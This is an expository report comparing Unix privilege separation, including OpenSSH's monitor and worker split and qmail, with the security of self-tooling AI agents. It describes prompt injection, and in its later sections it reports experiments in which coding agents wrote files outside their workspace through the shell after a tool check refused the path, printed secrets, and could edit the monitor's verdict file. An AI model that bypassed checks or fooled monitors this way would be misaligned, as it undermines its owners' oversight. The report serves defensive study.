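# Privilege separation from Unix daemons to AI agents that make their own tools

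## Unix privileges and agents that make their own tools

Privilege separation is a way of building a program to limit the harm that a mistake in one part can do. The program is divided into parts that run with different privileges and communicate through a narrow interface. A privilege is the right to perform an operation that the system restricts, such as reading a key file or opening a network connection. One part, the worker, handles everything that arrives from outside and has almost no privileges. Another part, a small monitor, has the rest and checks each request from the worker before carrying it out. Programmers developed the technique on Unix, the family of operating systems that began at Bell Laboratories around 1970 and now includes Linux. The standard example is the remote login program OpenSSH.

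AI agents raise a similar problem. An agent is a program in which a language model picks actions and ordinary code carries them out. Like a network server, it reads input from strangers, such as web pages and messages, and it often has access to its owner's files and passwords. Some agents, called self-tooling agents, also write or install new tools and use them in later work. People who build and study agents have begun to borrow ideas from Unix, and how many of those ideas make sense for agents depends on the details of both Unix and the agents.

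### Processes, user IDs and root

A running program on Unix is called a process. It can compute freely in its own memory, but to do anything else, such as open a file, send data or start another program, it has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. A process creates another process with a system call named fork. Ritchie and Thompson's *The UNIX Time-Sharing System*, first published in 1974, describes fork as splitting one process into two that have separate copies of the memory but share the same open files.

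Each process carries a user ID, a number that stands for a person or an account. Each file carries its owner's ID and bits that record who may read, write or execute it, and the kernel checks the process's user ID against these when the process opens the file. In fact, a process has several user IDs. According to the Linux manual's *credentials(7)* page, the real ID determines who owns the process, the effective ID governs what it may do, and the saved ID lets it restore an effective ID that it gave up earlier. (For files, Linux uses a fourth ID, which normally has the same value as the effective one.) A process that drops its privileges but keeps the old ID as its saved ID can take them back, and so can an attacker who controls the process.

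One Unix account, called root or the super-user, is exempt from the usual file permission checks. In *On the Security of UNIX*, Ritchie (1977) called the notion of a super-user "a theoretical, and usually practical, blemish on any protection scheme". He also admitted that Unix had not been developed with security realistically in mind.

A server that lets people log in over a network is a daemon, a program that runs in the background and waits for requests. It does what Ritchie and Thompson describe for a terminal on the machine itself: it reads a name and a password, looks them up in a password file, sets the process's user ID to that of the person, and starts a shell, the program that reads the person's commands. In the 1970s anyone could read the encrypted passwords, and Ritchie warned that guessing them was feasible up to a point because people chose short passwords or dictionary words.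 Later systems moved the encrypted passwords to a separate "shadow" file. The Linux manual's *shadow(5)* page says that regular users must not be able to read this file, and Indiana University's *About shadow passwords* says that a process that needs it must have root-level permission.

So the login server runs as root, which it also needs in order to switch to another user's ID. The same process parses any bytes a stranger sends over the network, and one parsing mistake can give that stranger access to every file on the machine. Privilege separation would move the network communication into a worker process with its own account. The monitor would keep the password file and only check whether a name and password match.

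File descriptors help with this division. When a process opens a file, the kernel checks permission and returns a small number, the descriptor, which the process uses for every later read or write. The descriptor keeps working even if the process then changes its user ID, and a child process inherits it. A root process can therefore open one file for an unprivileged child and give the child nothing else.

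Another common measure is chroot, a system call that changes which directory a process sees as the top of the file system. A worker whose top directory is empty has no files to open by name. Only a privileged process may make the call. According to the Linux manual's *chroot(2)* page, the call changes only how the kernel looks up path names. Its designers did not intend it as a security tool, so it can serve only as one layer of protection.

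The setuid bit, a flag on a program file, instead adds privileges. When anyone runs the program, the kernel gives the process the effective user ID of the file's owner. Users need to change their own passwords but may not write to the password file, so the command for changing passwords is a setuid program owned by root. Ritchie's example is a game whose players may update the score table by playing, but not by opening the file in an editor. The program's author has to make sure that the program uses the owner's privileges only for its intended purpose.

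### Least privilege, the reference monitor and the confused deputy

Privilege separation is based on least privilege, one of eight design principles that Saltzer and Schroeder listed in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Under this principle, every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder's main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also shortens investigations into the misuse of a privilege, because only the few programs that had it need an audit.

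The same list contains "separation of privilege", a different idea with a confusingly similar name. It means requiring two keys to open a lock, as with a bank's safe-deposit box, so that no single deception or breach of trust can open it. A login server can have either one without the other. It has separation of privilege if it demands both a password and a code from a phone, and privilege separation if it is split into a monitor and a worker.

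A third principle, complete mediation, requires a check on every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that remember the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since then. A Unix file descriptor is such a remembered result, a design that trades some security for speed and convenience.

Security engineers call a mechanism that does this checking a reference monitor. They judge it by three criteria that James Anderson set out in 1972: it must be tamper-proof, check every access, and be small enough to analyse and test completely. The criteria depend on one another, because a program that may skip the check becomes part of the protection mechanism and must also be tamper-proof and small. The trusted base is all the code that must be correct for the protection to hold. For the login server, it consists of the kernel and everything that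 runs as root, which without privilege separation includes the entire server.

A program can satisfy every permission check and still do damage. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells what Hardy calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Administrators gave the company's compiler, the program that turns source code into something the machine can run, the right to write files in its own system directory so that it could record statistics there. Users could also choose a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user chose the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write there, and the billing records were lost.

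Hardy finds fault with each of the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse file names in the system directory, but some users had legitimate reasons to write there. It could refuse a list of sensitive files, but then someone would have to revise the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until someone other than its author gave the compiler an extra privilege. In Hardy's diagnosis, the compiler ran with authority "stemming from two sources", its caller and its own licence, and could not state which it was using for a given file. Ritchie describes the same problem in an early Unix mail command, a setuid program owned by root that did not check whether its caller had the right to read the file it was sending.

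Tymshare first added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which this report calls capability tokens. A capability token is an unforgeable value that identifies a file and carries the right to use it. The caller would have had to supply a token for the debugging file, and a user with no right to the billing file would have had no token for it. A file descriptor is fairly similar, since the process that holds it can use the file without knowing its name or getting further permission.

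### The loop around the model

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. The language model only produces text, and a surrounding program, called the harness, turns some of that text into actions. A tool is an operation the harness lets the model call, such as writing a file, searching the web or running a shell command.

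The loop starts when a message arrives or a timer goes off. The harness gathers the chat history, notes from earlier sessions and descriptions of the available tools, and sends them to the model. If the reply contains a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the result to the messages and sends them all back. This repeats until the model signals that the task is complete or the harness reaches its step limit. Pirch and colleagues use the example of a user who wants next week's weather in a spreadsheet. The harness supplies the user's location from its stored notes, one tool call fetches the forecast, and another writes the file.

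Tools may be part of the harness or belong to a separate program, a tool server. The harness and the server commonly communicate through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in 2024. The server sends a description of each tool, and the harness passes the descriptions to the model. Skills are installable packages of instructions, sometimes with code, for a kind of task. Pirch and colleagues warn against mistaking a skill for a program. The model reads the instructions and then picks tool calls, so the same skill can lead to different calls depending on the task, the model and whatever else is in the text.

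The model receives the owner's request, the tool descriptions, the skills and the contents of the latest web page or email as text in the same context. Prompt injection is text in that material that makes the model follow someone else's instructions. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) explain that developers can't simply stop text in the context from influencing the model. A tool's documentation is useless unless it influences the model, and an agent summarising a bug report may do well to follow a reference to a related one. Whether a new instruction is helpful or an attack depends on its source and how much it changes the task, and current agents track the sources of instructions poorly.

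Like Hardy's compiler, an agent under prompt injection acts with its owner's authority on a stranger's words. Hardy's repair is harder to apply to an agent. The compiler opened its statistics file and its debugging file at separate points in the code, so a programmer could attach the right token to each, but a model's next action comes out of the whole text at once. Pirch and colleagues therefore do not trust the model, and treat it as an operating system treats a user, who may well fall for a phishing message. In their analogy, the harness is the kernel, tools are system calls and skills are programs. The last pairing is the loosest, given their own warning about skills. Many current agents do not fit the analogy, because the code that handles the model, runs the tools and opens the files sits in a single trust domain, much like the login server before privilege separation.

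### Four forms of self-tooling

Voyager, a Minecraft-playing agent from 2023, wrote small programs and kept the ones that worked in a library for later tasks. In *Large Language Models as Tool Makers* (2024), a strong model wrote Python functions that a cheaper model then used. The widely used example today is OpenClaw, an open-source agent released in November 2025. People run it on their own machines, with access to their email, calendars, files and shell. Pirch and colleagues report that by May 2026 it had more than 100 recorded vulnerabilities and more than 360,000 stars on GitHub, making it the site's sixth most-starred project.

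The mildest way for an agent to make its own tool is to write a throwaway script. For example, an agent that has to rename four hundred files might write twenty lines of code, run them through its shell tool and never use them again. The script runs with the shell tool's privileges. It can do harm while it runs, but it doesn't give the agent a new operation to call later.

OpenClaw's documentation page *Skill Workshop* describes skills that the agent writes for itself after difficult work with many steps. By default, a background run also reviews a conversation once the model has gone through ten iterations, and saves any procedure that looks worth keeping. Each skill is a file of instructions, which can have scripts alongside it. Changes take effect immediately, and OpenClaw keeps the previous version so that the owner can undo them. An earlier design held back every new skill until a person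 approved it. The project's blog post about that design, also titled *Skill Workshop*, explained that an owner can ignore one bad answer, but a bad skill "can become part of how future work is done".

The agent can also install a package or skill that somebody else wrote. Pirch and colleagues count more than a million skills for OpenClaw-style agents on marketplaces. The *OpenClaw AI Agents* page from Bau Lab, a research group, describes installing needed tools and fixing bugs as ordinary behaviour for the agents. Because the agent chooses code that a stranger wrote, the owner may not know what the code does or even that it is installed.

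Finally, an agent can edit its own configuration. OpenClaw-style agents keep their instructions, preferences and memory in text files, which the harness uses to build each prompt. By rewriting these files, an agent can change its later behaviour without adding any code. Pirch and colleagues point out that such files only guide the model and enforce nothing, so a security rule in one of them holds only until some later text overrides it. OpenClaw can also modify its own program code. It is then editing the harness that should be checking it, which violates Anderson's first criterion outright.

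### Operations that did not exist at the start

The login server's developers knew everything it would do before it ran. They could write a monitor that served the few requests the server would make and refused the rest, and a reviewer could check the list of requests against the code. But an agent that makes its own tools adds operations while it is running.

New operations don't necessarily require new privileges. Unix users have always written their own programs, and the kernel runs each program with the privileges of the person who starts it. A script that an agent writes can run under a restricted account in the same way. It is harder to keep the interface between worker and monitor narrow. When a worker asks the monitor to check one name against one password, the monitor has a specific request to verify. If the agent can invent new kinds of request, somebody has to decide what each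 kind may access. Letting the monitor accept arbitrary commands avoids that decision, but then the interface is no longer narrow.

The developer of a phone app can list the permissions it needs, and an outsider can examine the code to see whether the list is reasonable. Christodorescu and colleagues write that with an agent there is "no fixed program to analyze". In their example, an owner tells an agent to comment on a particular issue in GitLab, a site for managing software projects. Least privilege would allow the agent only to open that issue and write in the comment box. When the owner next asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs a different set of privileges, and no developer wrote down either set in advance. OpenClaw loosens control further, because the allowlists that limit an agent's other skills do not apply to the ones it has written and saved itself.

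Saltzer and Schroeder described the general form of this problem in 1975, writing that a system becomes much more complex once running programs can request changes to who may access what. Their example was the question of whether there is any way O'Hara could access file X. Answering it requires checking O'Hara's present permissions, whether he can change the permissions on X, whether he can change the rule about who may change them, and so on. For a self-tooling agent, the check must also cover every tool it could write or install before it next tries to open the file.

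## How OpenSSH and the mail servers were split, and what that contained

OpenSSH is a free implementation of SSH, a protocol for encrypted remote login. Its server needs root near the start of a session to check the password and switch to the user's ID, but it also needs root later. The two sides can replace their encryption keys mid-session, and each time the server must prove its identity again with its private host key, which only root may read. A logged-in user can also ask for a new terminal at any time, and creating one requires root. So the process that served a connection used to stay root until the user logged out, and it parsed data from the network the whole time.

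To solve this, Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003) divided the server itself instead of putting a sandbox around it. They pointed out in *Preventing Privilege Escalation* that a sandbox cannot detect whether anyone has logged in yet, so it would have to allow everything that a logged-in user may do. An attacker who took over the server before logging in could then do all of it too.

### A login through the split server

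A listening process, running as root, forks a child for every new connection. This child becomes the monitor. It creates a pair of connected sockets as a private channel, then forks again to make the worker (called the "slave" in the paper). Before reading anything from the network, the worker uses chroot to change its root directory to an empty one in which it can't create files. It then changes its user ID and group ID to numbers that nothing else on the machine uses. The chroot call has to come first because it requires root privileges. The kernel also marks a process that has given up root this way, so that only root can send it signals or attach a debugger to it. Workers for different connections share a user ID, and the mark keeps a compromised worker from interfering with the others.

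From then on the worker handles all communication with the client. When it needs something that requires privileges, it sends the monitor a message containing a length, a one-byte request type, and the data. The monitor looks up the type in a table that lists the function for each type and the conditions for using it. Some requests are valid only once. If the worker sends a request that the table does not currently permit, the monitor exits.

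The table permits different requests at each stage of the login. At the start, the worker can make only two. It can ask for the numbers it needs for the key exchange, the step in which client and server agree on an encryption key, because it can't open the file that contains them. It can also ask for a signature that proves the server's identity. After the exchange, it can only ask the monitor to look up a user name. The monitor remembers the name and replies whether that user may log in. Only then does the monitor accept a password, and it answers yes or no.

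The monitor keeps its own record of whether a login succeeded, so a compromised worker gains nothing by claiming that it did. When a login requires the user to answer a challenge instead of giving a password, the monitor also generates the challenge. The lecture notes in MIT CSAIL's *Privilege separation in OpenSSH* explain that the monitor has to check the result, which is meaningful only if the challenge is fresh.

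The monitor keeps the host key and signs with it for the worker. The worker sends a hash, a short fingerprint of the values that client and server have exchanged, and gets back a signature on it. If the worker had the key, an attacker who captured the worker could copy the key and impersonate the server for as long as it stayed in use. According to the MIT notes, an attacker might use the signature to impersonate the server in one other connection, but each later connection would need a signature on new random values. The other requests are similarly limited. For example, the worker can ask about one user name but can't get the list of users.

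Most requests are for information, like this one. Provos and colleagues describe two other kinds. In one, the worker needs a file descriptor. When a user wants a terminal, the monitor opens a device owned by root, makes the user its owner, and passes the open descriptor to the worker through the socket.

The remaining kind, a change of identity, was the hardest to implement. After login the worker should run as the user, but Unix has no portable way for a process without root to switch to another user. So the worker packs up its state and exits, and the monitor forks a new worker, which takes on the user's ID and unpacks the state. The state includes the encryption keys, packet counters, unprocessed data and compression state. Compression was awkward because its library, zlib, allocates its own memory. The original implementation gave zlib substitute memory functions that kept its data in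 a region shared with the monitor. OpenSSH's developers removed the shared memory in 2016, when they stopped compressing data before login. The MIT notes describe the code as complex, with bugs of its own.

The designers also considered leaving the first worker running to encrypt and decrypt the traffic, and starting another process for the user's shell. That would have avoided the transfer of state, but it would have required an extra process for every login and more copying of data. They saw little gain in security, since someone who has logged in can already run any command as that user, unless the server restricts which commands its users may run.

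### What it cost and how much it covered

Provos and colleagues changed about 950 of OpenSSH's 44,000 lines. Many of the changes just wrapped an existing function call so that the monitor would carry it out. The monitor and the code for packing up state added about 3,000 lines. On a laptop with a 1.13 GHz Pentium III, an uncompressed login took 0.767 seconds before the split and 0.774 seconds after it, a difference smaller than the reported error in either figure. Transferring a 10 MB file took almost as long before the split (1.989 seconds) as after it (1.994 seconds), because bulk data never passes between worker and monitor.

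In OpenSSH, including the code it uses from zlib and the encryption library OpenSSL, 17,589 lines (67.7%) ran without privileges and 8,391 ran with them. Almost half of the privileged lines came from OpenSSL, others checked passwords and keys, and only 900 belonged to the monitor itself. So the part of the server that had to be correct was about nine times as large as the monitor's own code, and some of it had to handle data from strangers, such as a signature that the monitor had to verify.

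The authors then went through five flaws that people had found in OpenSSH or its libraries.

| Flaw | When an attacker could use it | Result without the split | Result with the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integer overflow in code that processes network packets | Before login | Root | Control of the unprivileged worker |
| Memory error in zlib | Before login | Root | Control of the unprivileged worker |
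| Error in challenge-response login | Before login | Root | Control of the unprivileged worker |
| Off-by-one error in the channel code | After login | Root | The user's own privileges |
| Error in passing Kerberos tickets, a kind of login credential | After login | Root | The user's own privileges |

Some of these flaws were unknown when the authors built the split, so they could not have designed the boundary around them. No audit of OpenSSH's own source code could have found the zlib error.

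*Preventing Privilege Escalation* estimates from its line counts that two thirds of future programming errors would not lead to an escalation of privilege. The paper calls this a back-of-the-envelope analysis, and the estimate assumes that bugs are spread evenly over the code. If privileged code instead has *d* times as many bugs per line as unprivileged code, the share of bugs on the unprivileged side is 0.677 / (0.677 + 0.323*d*). That share is 81% if *d* is one half and 51% if *d* is two. The paper recommends concentrating audits on the privileged third, which should lower *d*. All five flaws in the table were on the unprivileged side, a higher share than the estimated two thirds. But five is a small number, and people also look for bugs first in code that parses a stranger's data.

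Some errors fall outside the estimate because the attacker doesn't need to escape from the worker. OpenSSH's *release 10.3* changed a rule about certificates, which are signed statements that vouch for a user's key. Under one configuration, a certificate that listed no names had counted as valid for every name, so a certificate issued by mistake could log its holder in as any user who trusted the issuer. The developers had made the rule that way on purpose, so a monitor following it would approve the login and start the shell. OpenSSH's *release 10.4* (2026) fixed a setting that was supposed to disable all forwarding of network traffic but failed to disable tunnels, a flaw that would be just as serious if the whole server ran without root.

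### regreSSHion

In July 2024 the security firm Qualys reported finding the most serious kind of flaw in the privileged side of OpenSSH. According to its advisory, *regreSSHion* (2024), an attacker could run code as root without logging in on Linux systems that use the common C library glibc.

The server gives each client a limited time to log in, 120 seconds by default. When the time runs out, a timer interrupts the process, whatever it is doing. The code that then ran wrote a log message using functions that are unsafe to call in the middle of another operation, which may have left memory half updated. This code was privileged and had no sandbox around it, so the attacker did not have to get past the worker's empty directory or the table of requests.

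The name is a pun on "regression". Mark Dowd had reported the same fault in 2006, and the developers had fixed it. In October 2020 a revision of the logging code accidentally removed the safeguard, and the fault stayed in the server for more than three years. OpenSSH's *release 9.8* (2024) reports that the demonstrated attack took six to eight hours of continuous connections on average, under laboratory conditions on 32-bit Linux. At the time, the developers believed an attack on 64-bit systems was possible, but nobody had demonstrated one. OpenBSD was not affected because its version of the server calls a safer logging function.

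A similar flaw in the worker allows an unusually direct comparison. Solar Designer (2024) described it in *Re*, a reply to Qualys on a public mailing list, as a race in the same timer code. In OpenSSH 8.7 and 8.8, that code called a cleanup function that was harmless as the project had written it, but Red Hat's packages added audit logging to the function, which made it unsafe. Miller (2024), an OpenSSH developer, complained in *Re* that the public vulnerability record did not make clear that only Red Hat's versions and users of its patch were affected. Solar Designer judged the immediate impact lower than regreSSHion's because the worker has fewer privileges. Nobody had tried to exploit the Red Hat flaw, so the comparison is based on what each process was allowed to do.

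The fix for regreSSHion moved the unsafe work out of the timer code and into the listening process, which can do it during normal execution. Qualys warned that the fix might be hard to apply to older versions because it was part of a large change built on an even larger one. That larger change began dividing the server in a new way.

### From one program to several

Damien Miller announced that division in *Splitting sshd* (Miller 2024) on 17 May 2024, two days before Qualys contacted the project, so it was not a response to regreSSHion. Until then the listener, the monitor and the workers had all run from one program file, sshd. Because fork copies the parent's memory, each worker started with everything the monitor had loaded, including code it would never use and secrets, such as the host keys, that the server then had to erase. A process can instead use the exec system call, which replaces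 its memory with a new program from disk. Miller said he wanted all the privileged code in a completely separate program from the unprivileged code.

OpenSSH 9.8 kept the listener in one program and moved the code that handles each connection into another, sshd-session. The listener became much smaller because it no longer had to implement the SSH protocol. OpenSSH also dropped support for running without privilege separation, which by then was possible only by changing the code.

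But the monitor and its workers still shared sshd-session. Miller (2024) laid out the remaining steps in *Splitting of sshd binaries in 9.8?*. The worker that runs before login would get its own program first, followed by the worker that runs after login and a helper for PAM, the system's configurable login checks. In OpenSSH's *release 10.0* (2025), the developers took the next step by moving the user authentication code into a program called sshd-auth. Code that strangers can reach before login now has an "entirely disjoint address space" from the code that handles the rest of the connection, and it leaves memory once the login is over.

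Separate programs can't inherit each other's data, so one has to send it and the other has to check what arrives. In July 2026 the OpenSSH developers tightened the checks on connection state passed between the server's processes, citing attacks on sshd-auth and sshd-session. They also reworked the configuration code so the processes could pass settings to each other more exactly. This broke some option names, which they fixed a month later.

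On Linux, the server can put a sandbox around the worker to limit its system calls. The same release also made the server stop if this sandbox fails to start. Previously, the server logged an error and carried on, so an owner who did not read the logs might have believed the sandbox was running when it was not.

The newest changes come at a time when bugs are much easier to find. In *release 10.5* (August 2026), the OpenSSH developers say they received many security reports that AI models had produced or helped with. Many had no security impact, but in several cases another researcher later found the same bug independently. The developers infer that attackers can probably find these bugs too, so they are releasing fixes more often. They also narrowed what the server will do for a client. The server now rejects a public key of a forbidden type before parsing it, so an unauthenticated client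 can reach less of the parsing code. When the server proves to a client that it owns its host keys, it now signs at most once with each key.

### Mail and file servers

Mail servers had a similar problem in the 1990s. Sendmail, then the most popular, ran entirely as root. Daniel Bernstein complained in 1995 that its design made any minor bug in its 41,000 lines a major security risk, and fourteen security holes were found in the next two years. His own mail server, qmail, divides the work among small programs, as he describes in *The qmail security guarantee*. One program receives mail from the network, another manages the queue, and a group of programs sends mail to other machines. These three parts run under separate accounts, and none trusts the others. Only two programs run as root, and only one is setuid, which only adds messages to the queue.

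For local delivery, qmail starts a program under the recipient's user ID. If the recipient has left instructions in a file, such as forwarding the mail or running a command on it, the kernel checks whether that user may read the file and runs any command with that user's privileges. Sendmail kept track of users and their permissions itself, which took a good deal of extra code. Bernstein recalls once finding, as a user, that Sendmail had occasionally run his program under somebody else's ID.

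Postfix, a mail server by Wietse Venema, also runs as separate processes, most with low privileges and a restricted root directory. The first release had about 30,000 lines of code, and its developers argued that the security of a program that complex should not depend on a single mechanism. Administrators can also turn off processes that a machine does not need. Safari Books Online's *Postfix Security* gives the example of a firewall that only relays mail and therefore needs none of the parts for local delivery.

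These mail servers are divided along the route of a message, which passes from one program to the next. A login server can't be divided this way as easily, because the worker and the monitor have to communicate repeatedly during a login, and the worker then has to become a different user. Chris Evans's file server, vsftpd, is closer to OpenSSH. Its unprivileged part requests information and file descriptors, though Provos and colleagues considered its separation less extensive than their own.

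### Bernstein's objection

Bernstein, who wrote qmail, came to doubt that the separation had done any good. In *Some thoughts on security after ten years of qmail 1.0* (2007), he called the principle of least privilege "fundamentally wrong" and argued that taking privileges away from a program may reduce the damage from some holes but almost never fixes them.

Bernstein uses his own program, qmail, as an example. He had boasted in its documentation that an attacker who took over the programs that handle network mail still could not take over the system. But an attacker who controlled the program for outgoing mail could read and alter everyone's outgoing messages, which Bernstein later called a security disaster. Another example is the helper that the Netscape browser used to look up websites' network addresses. Researchers had confined it so that it couldn't access the disk, but a bug in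 the helper still let an attacker supply false addresses and hijack the user's web connections, so somebody had to fix the bug with or without the confinement.

Bernstein wanted programmers to make fewer errors, write less code and trust less of it. He counted nearly all of qmail as trusted code, because nearly all of it could affect some user's mail or files. He credited qmail's security record to its small size and low number of bugs, and wrote that minimising privileges "didn't help at all". He knew of four bugs in the 1.0 releases, none of them a security hole.

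Bernstein's own method for reducing trusted code nevertheless uses largely the same Unix tools that OpenSSH uses on its worker. His example is a program that converts a JPEG picture to a plain bitmap. He described how to run it with an empty root directory, its own user ID, a memory limit and no permission to open files or start processes. An attacker who takes over the converter with a malicious picture can then choose what bitmap comes out, but he could have done that anyway by sending a different picture. Bernstein adds a stricter test of success, that the captured program must not be able to do anything to anyone that its input could not have done legitimately.

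OpenSSH's worker comes fairly close to passing this test. Before login it serves a single client, so an attacker who captures it mostly gains control over his own connection. He can guess passwords, but he could already do that from outside. After login the worker has the privileges of a user who could already run commands. But in the 2003 design, a captured worker could still misuse its one signature, use up the machine's memory, or open network connections to other machines that trust the server's address. Provos and colleagues admitted the last two and suggested resource limits and an additional sandbox.

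So Bernstein's objection is strongest against a split that leaves something valuable in the exposed part, as qmail's did with outgoing mail, and weaker against splitting in general. Provos and colleagues claimed only to make most bugs less harmful, not to remove them, and the many recent bug reports for OpenSSH suggest that even very careful programmers leave some bugs in their code.

Bernstein's evidence from qmail is also less clear than it seemed in 2007. In *Quelques pensées de Bernstein sur la sécurité*, Stéphane Bortzmeyer (2010) calls it intellectually dishonest that Bernstein compares qmail only with Sendmail and leaves out Postfix, Exim and Courier. Postfix is the most important omission here because it also had a modular design. A comparison with Sendmail alone can't show whether qmail owed its record to having few bugs or to being split into separate pieces.

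In 2005 Georgi Guninski reported a set of bugs in qmail. Bernstein denied that anyone could exploit them, since nobody gives gigabytes of memory to the program that receives mail, and he did not fix them. In 2020 Qualys found that the bugs also affected the local delivery program, and that none of the qmail packages it examined limited that program's memory. Help Net Security's *Vulnerability in Qmail mail transport agent allows RCE* (2020) reports that a working attack on Debian's package let an outsider run commands as almost any user except root. Bernstein replied that he runs every qmail service with a low memory limit and recommends that others do so. That limit stops the attack by restricting the program, but it does not fix the bugs.

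The exception for root fits qmail's design, in which local delivery runs as the recipient and never as root. The attacker could not take over the whole machine but could read and change the files of nearly everyone who used it, which for most of those people would have been just as bad.

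## Listing what an agent can do and where each action is checked

A reviewer can learn everything OpenSSH's worker is allowed to request by reading the monitor's table of requests. An agent usually has no such table, so anyone who wants to divide it into privileged and unprivileged parts first has to list what the agent can reach, which component checks each action, and whether the agent could get the same result by a route that avoids the check. Without the last item, a reviewer cannot tell whether mediation is complete.

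The inventory also has to describe actions in enough detail to tell them apart. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that Android can check permissions when an app calls a protected service, while an agent calls its tools from a natural-language prompt with no layer in between where permissions could be checked. Some browser agents have only clicks and keystrokes as tools. Listing "may click" for such an agent would be accurate but useless, since one click opens a page and another deletes an account. A sandbox called ceLLMate instead checks the web requests that the clicks produce, because those requests show what the agent is doing.

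In 2026 two groups of researchers compiled inventories of real products, and both used the operating system as their guide.

### A checklist from operating-system textbooks

In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) took 116 operating-system mechanisms from standard textbooks, such as file permissions, memory limits and audit logs, and looked for the counterpart of each in product documentation, source code and research on agents. (Ring 0 is the processor's most privileged level, where the kernel runs.) Because the list comes from outside agent research, it can reveal gaps that nobody has attacked yet. The team gave each mechanism at least one of five verdicts.

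| Verdict | Meaning | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isomorphic | Works essentially as it does in an operating system | Reading a file | 11 |
| Degraded | The function exists, but its protection depends on the model's obedience or on a check that another route avoids | A path check in the file tool that does not apply to the shell | 26 |
| Missing | No counterpart found | A memory limit for each task | 65 |
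| Mutated | Present, but different enough that the usual reasoning fails | Resuming a session, which restores its text but not its live state | 14 |
| Novel | A problem that operating systems do not have | Tokens, a computing resource that is also money | 9 |

Each of the nine novel entries also has a second verdict, so the counts add up to more than 116. Li and colleagues used Anderson's criteria for a reference monitor to separate isomorphic entries from degraded ones. A rule in the agent's prompt fails all three criteria because the model may not follow it, injected text can override it, and nobody can verify in advance how the model will respond to it. Li and colleagues consider "degraded" the most dangerous verdict because the system appears to have protection.

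Of the 11 mechanisms that carried over intact, seven are ordinary functions. The other four are protections: separate memory for each process, virtual machines, sandboxes, and hooks (code that runs before a tool call and can block it). All four act at the boundary between the agent and the host computer. The researchers found nothing inside the agent like the boundary between OpenSSH's worker and monitor. They cite privilege separation in servers as a model for limiting the authority an agent starts with.

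The 65 missing mechanisms include conveniences such as a debugger, and five entries only refer to another part of the list, so 65 is not a count of vulnerabilities. An owner can supply some of the missing mechanisms from outside, for example by using the host system to limit the agent's memory, although that limit applies to the whole agent, not to each task. The researchers based 84 of their verdicts only on their own analysis of documentation and design. They tested 25 in experiments, which confirmed 16, made seven more precise and changed two from missing to degraded. If the untested verdicts changed at the same rate, at least half of the 116 mechanisms would still be missing, but this estimate is rough because the researchers chose the 25 for being testable and unclear from the documentation.

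### Checks that sit in a single tool

The thirteen experiments used three command-line coding agents: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. Each run used a fresh container with no route to the internet. In some runs, a script replaced the model and issued tool calls, which shows what the harness blocks no matter what a model does. In others, all three agents used the same real model, gpt-6.1-sol, so differences between them came from the harness and its prompts. Li and colleagues repeated each real-model test five times and note that even five identical results are compatible with a true rate as low as 57%.

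One experiment asked three agents to write a file outside the workspace, the project folder they are supposed to stay in. In their default and "edits" modes, Codex CLI relied on a kernel sandbox and Claude Code on asking the user, and both protections held. Bypass mode switches these protections off. In that mode, Gemini CLI's file tool still rejected the path, but a shell command wrote to the same place in all three agents. When the real model chose the actions, Gemini CLI wrote the file through its shell in all five runs, in four of them after its file tool had rejected the path. It did this to complete the assigned task, with no attacker involved.

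Unix does not have this gap for ordinary files, because the kernel's check applies to the whole process, whichever program or function makes the request. A path check in a file tool is more like a check that one program makes and another program with the same user ID skips.

The network results were similar. The built-in fetch tools of Claude Code and Gemini CLI check whether an address belongs to an internal server, but a shell command could reach such a server in all three agents. Codex CLI has no fetch tool, and its model used the shell to reach the server in all five runs. Gemini CLI's model did so once. Claude Code's model never tried, which reflects the model's habits rather than a restriction in the harness.

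Three further results bear on privilege separation:

- In bypass mode, all three agents could overwrite their own settings files, and Gemini CLI could also do so in edits mode. The experiment did not test whether the programs then adopted the new settings.
- A sub-agent, a second agent that the first one starts for part of a task, could write outside the workspace exactly when its parent could, in 45 runs out of 45. OpenSSH's worker also starts with its parent's privileges but then gives them up, a step that these agents leave out.
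- A process could read the environment variables of another process of the same user, where programs often keep passwords and access keys. When asked to read such a secret, Codex CLI's model printed it in five runs out of five and Claude Code's in four. Gemini CLI's model masked it every time, but the harness would have let it through.

Li and colleagues also looked for a separate process that parses untrusted files, which would be the closest thing to OpenSSH's worker. Claude Code started a helper with restricted system calls whenever it read a file, even plain text. They found no such helper in Gemini CLI and no process reserved for risky formats in either agent, though their sampling could have missed a short-lived process.

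Claude Code and Codex CLI can also have a second model, called a monitor, approve or block actions. When the monitor's replies were malformed, empty or absent, the harness blocked the action in all ten combinations tested, after one to three minutes of retries. The monitor approved all 30 harmless actions in Codex CLI and 14 of 15 in Claude Code. But it reads text that comes from the agent it is judging, and Codex CLI stores the verdict in a file that the agent can write to. The tests did not include attempts to persuade the monitor to approve a harmful action, so its resistance to a real attack remains unknown.

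### Records that the agent writes and later trusts

File permissions help less with the agent's own records, because the agent is supposed to write them and the kernel can't distinguish a poisoned note from a useful one. In the experiments, text that an agent saved in its memory file was loaded as instructions in the next session, and a note in the user's general memory file was loaded in every project. Deleting the file did not remove the text, since the session transcript still contained it.

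A bigger problem is that the agents check the format of a transcript record but not where it came from. When the user resumed a session, all three agents loaded a forged record as though the user had written it, in all 24 runs. They ignored forged records only when the format was wrong. Li and colleagues do not call this an exploit, because a forger needs write access to the user's files. But an agent generally has that access, and in bypass mode both Claude Code and Codex CLI could rewrite their own transcripts. The permission mode, at least, did not carry over into the resumed session.

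From the mutated and novel entries, the researchers draw five problems for which they say no operating-system defence transfers:

1. The agent writes its own audit log, so nobody has a reliable record to check the other defences against.
2. Resuming a session restores records without verifying them.
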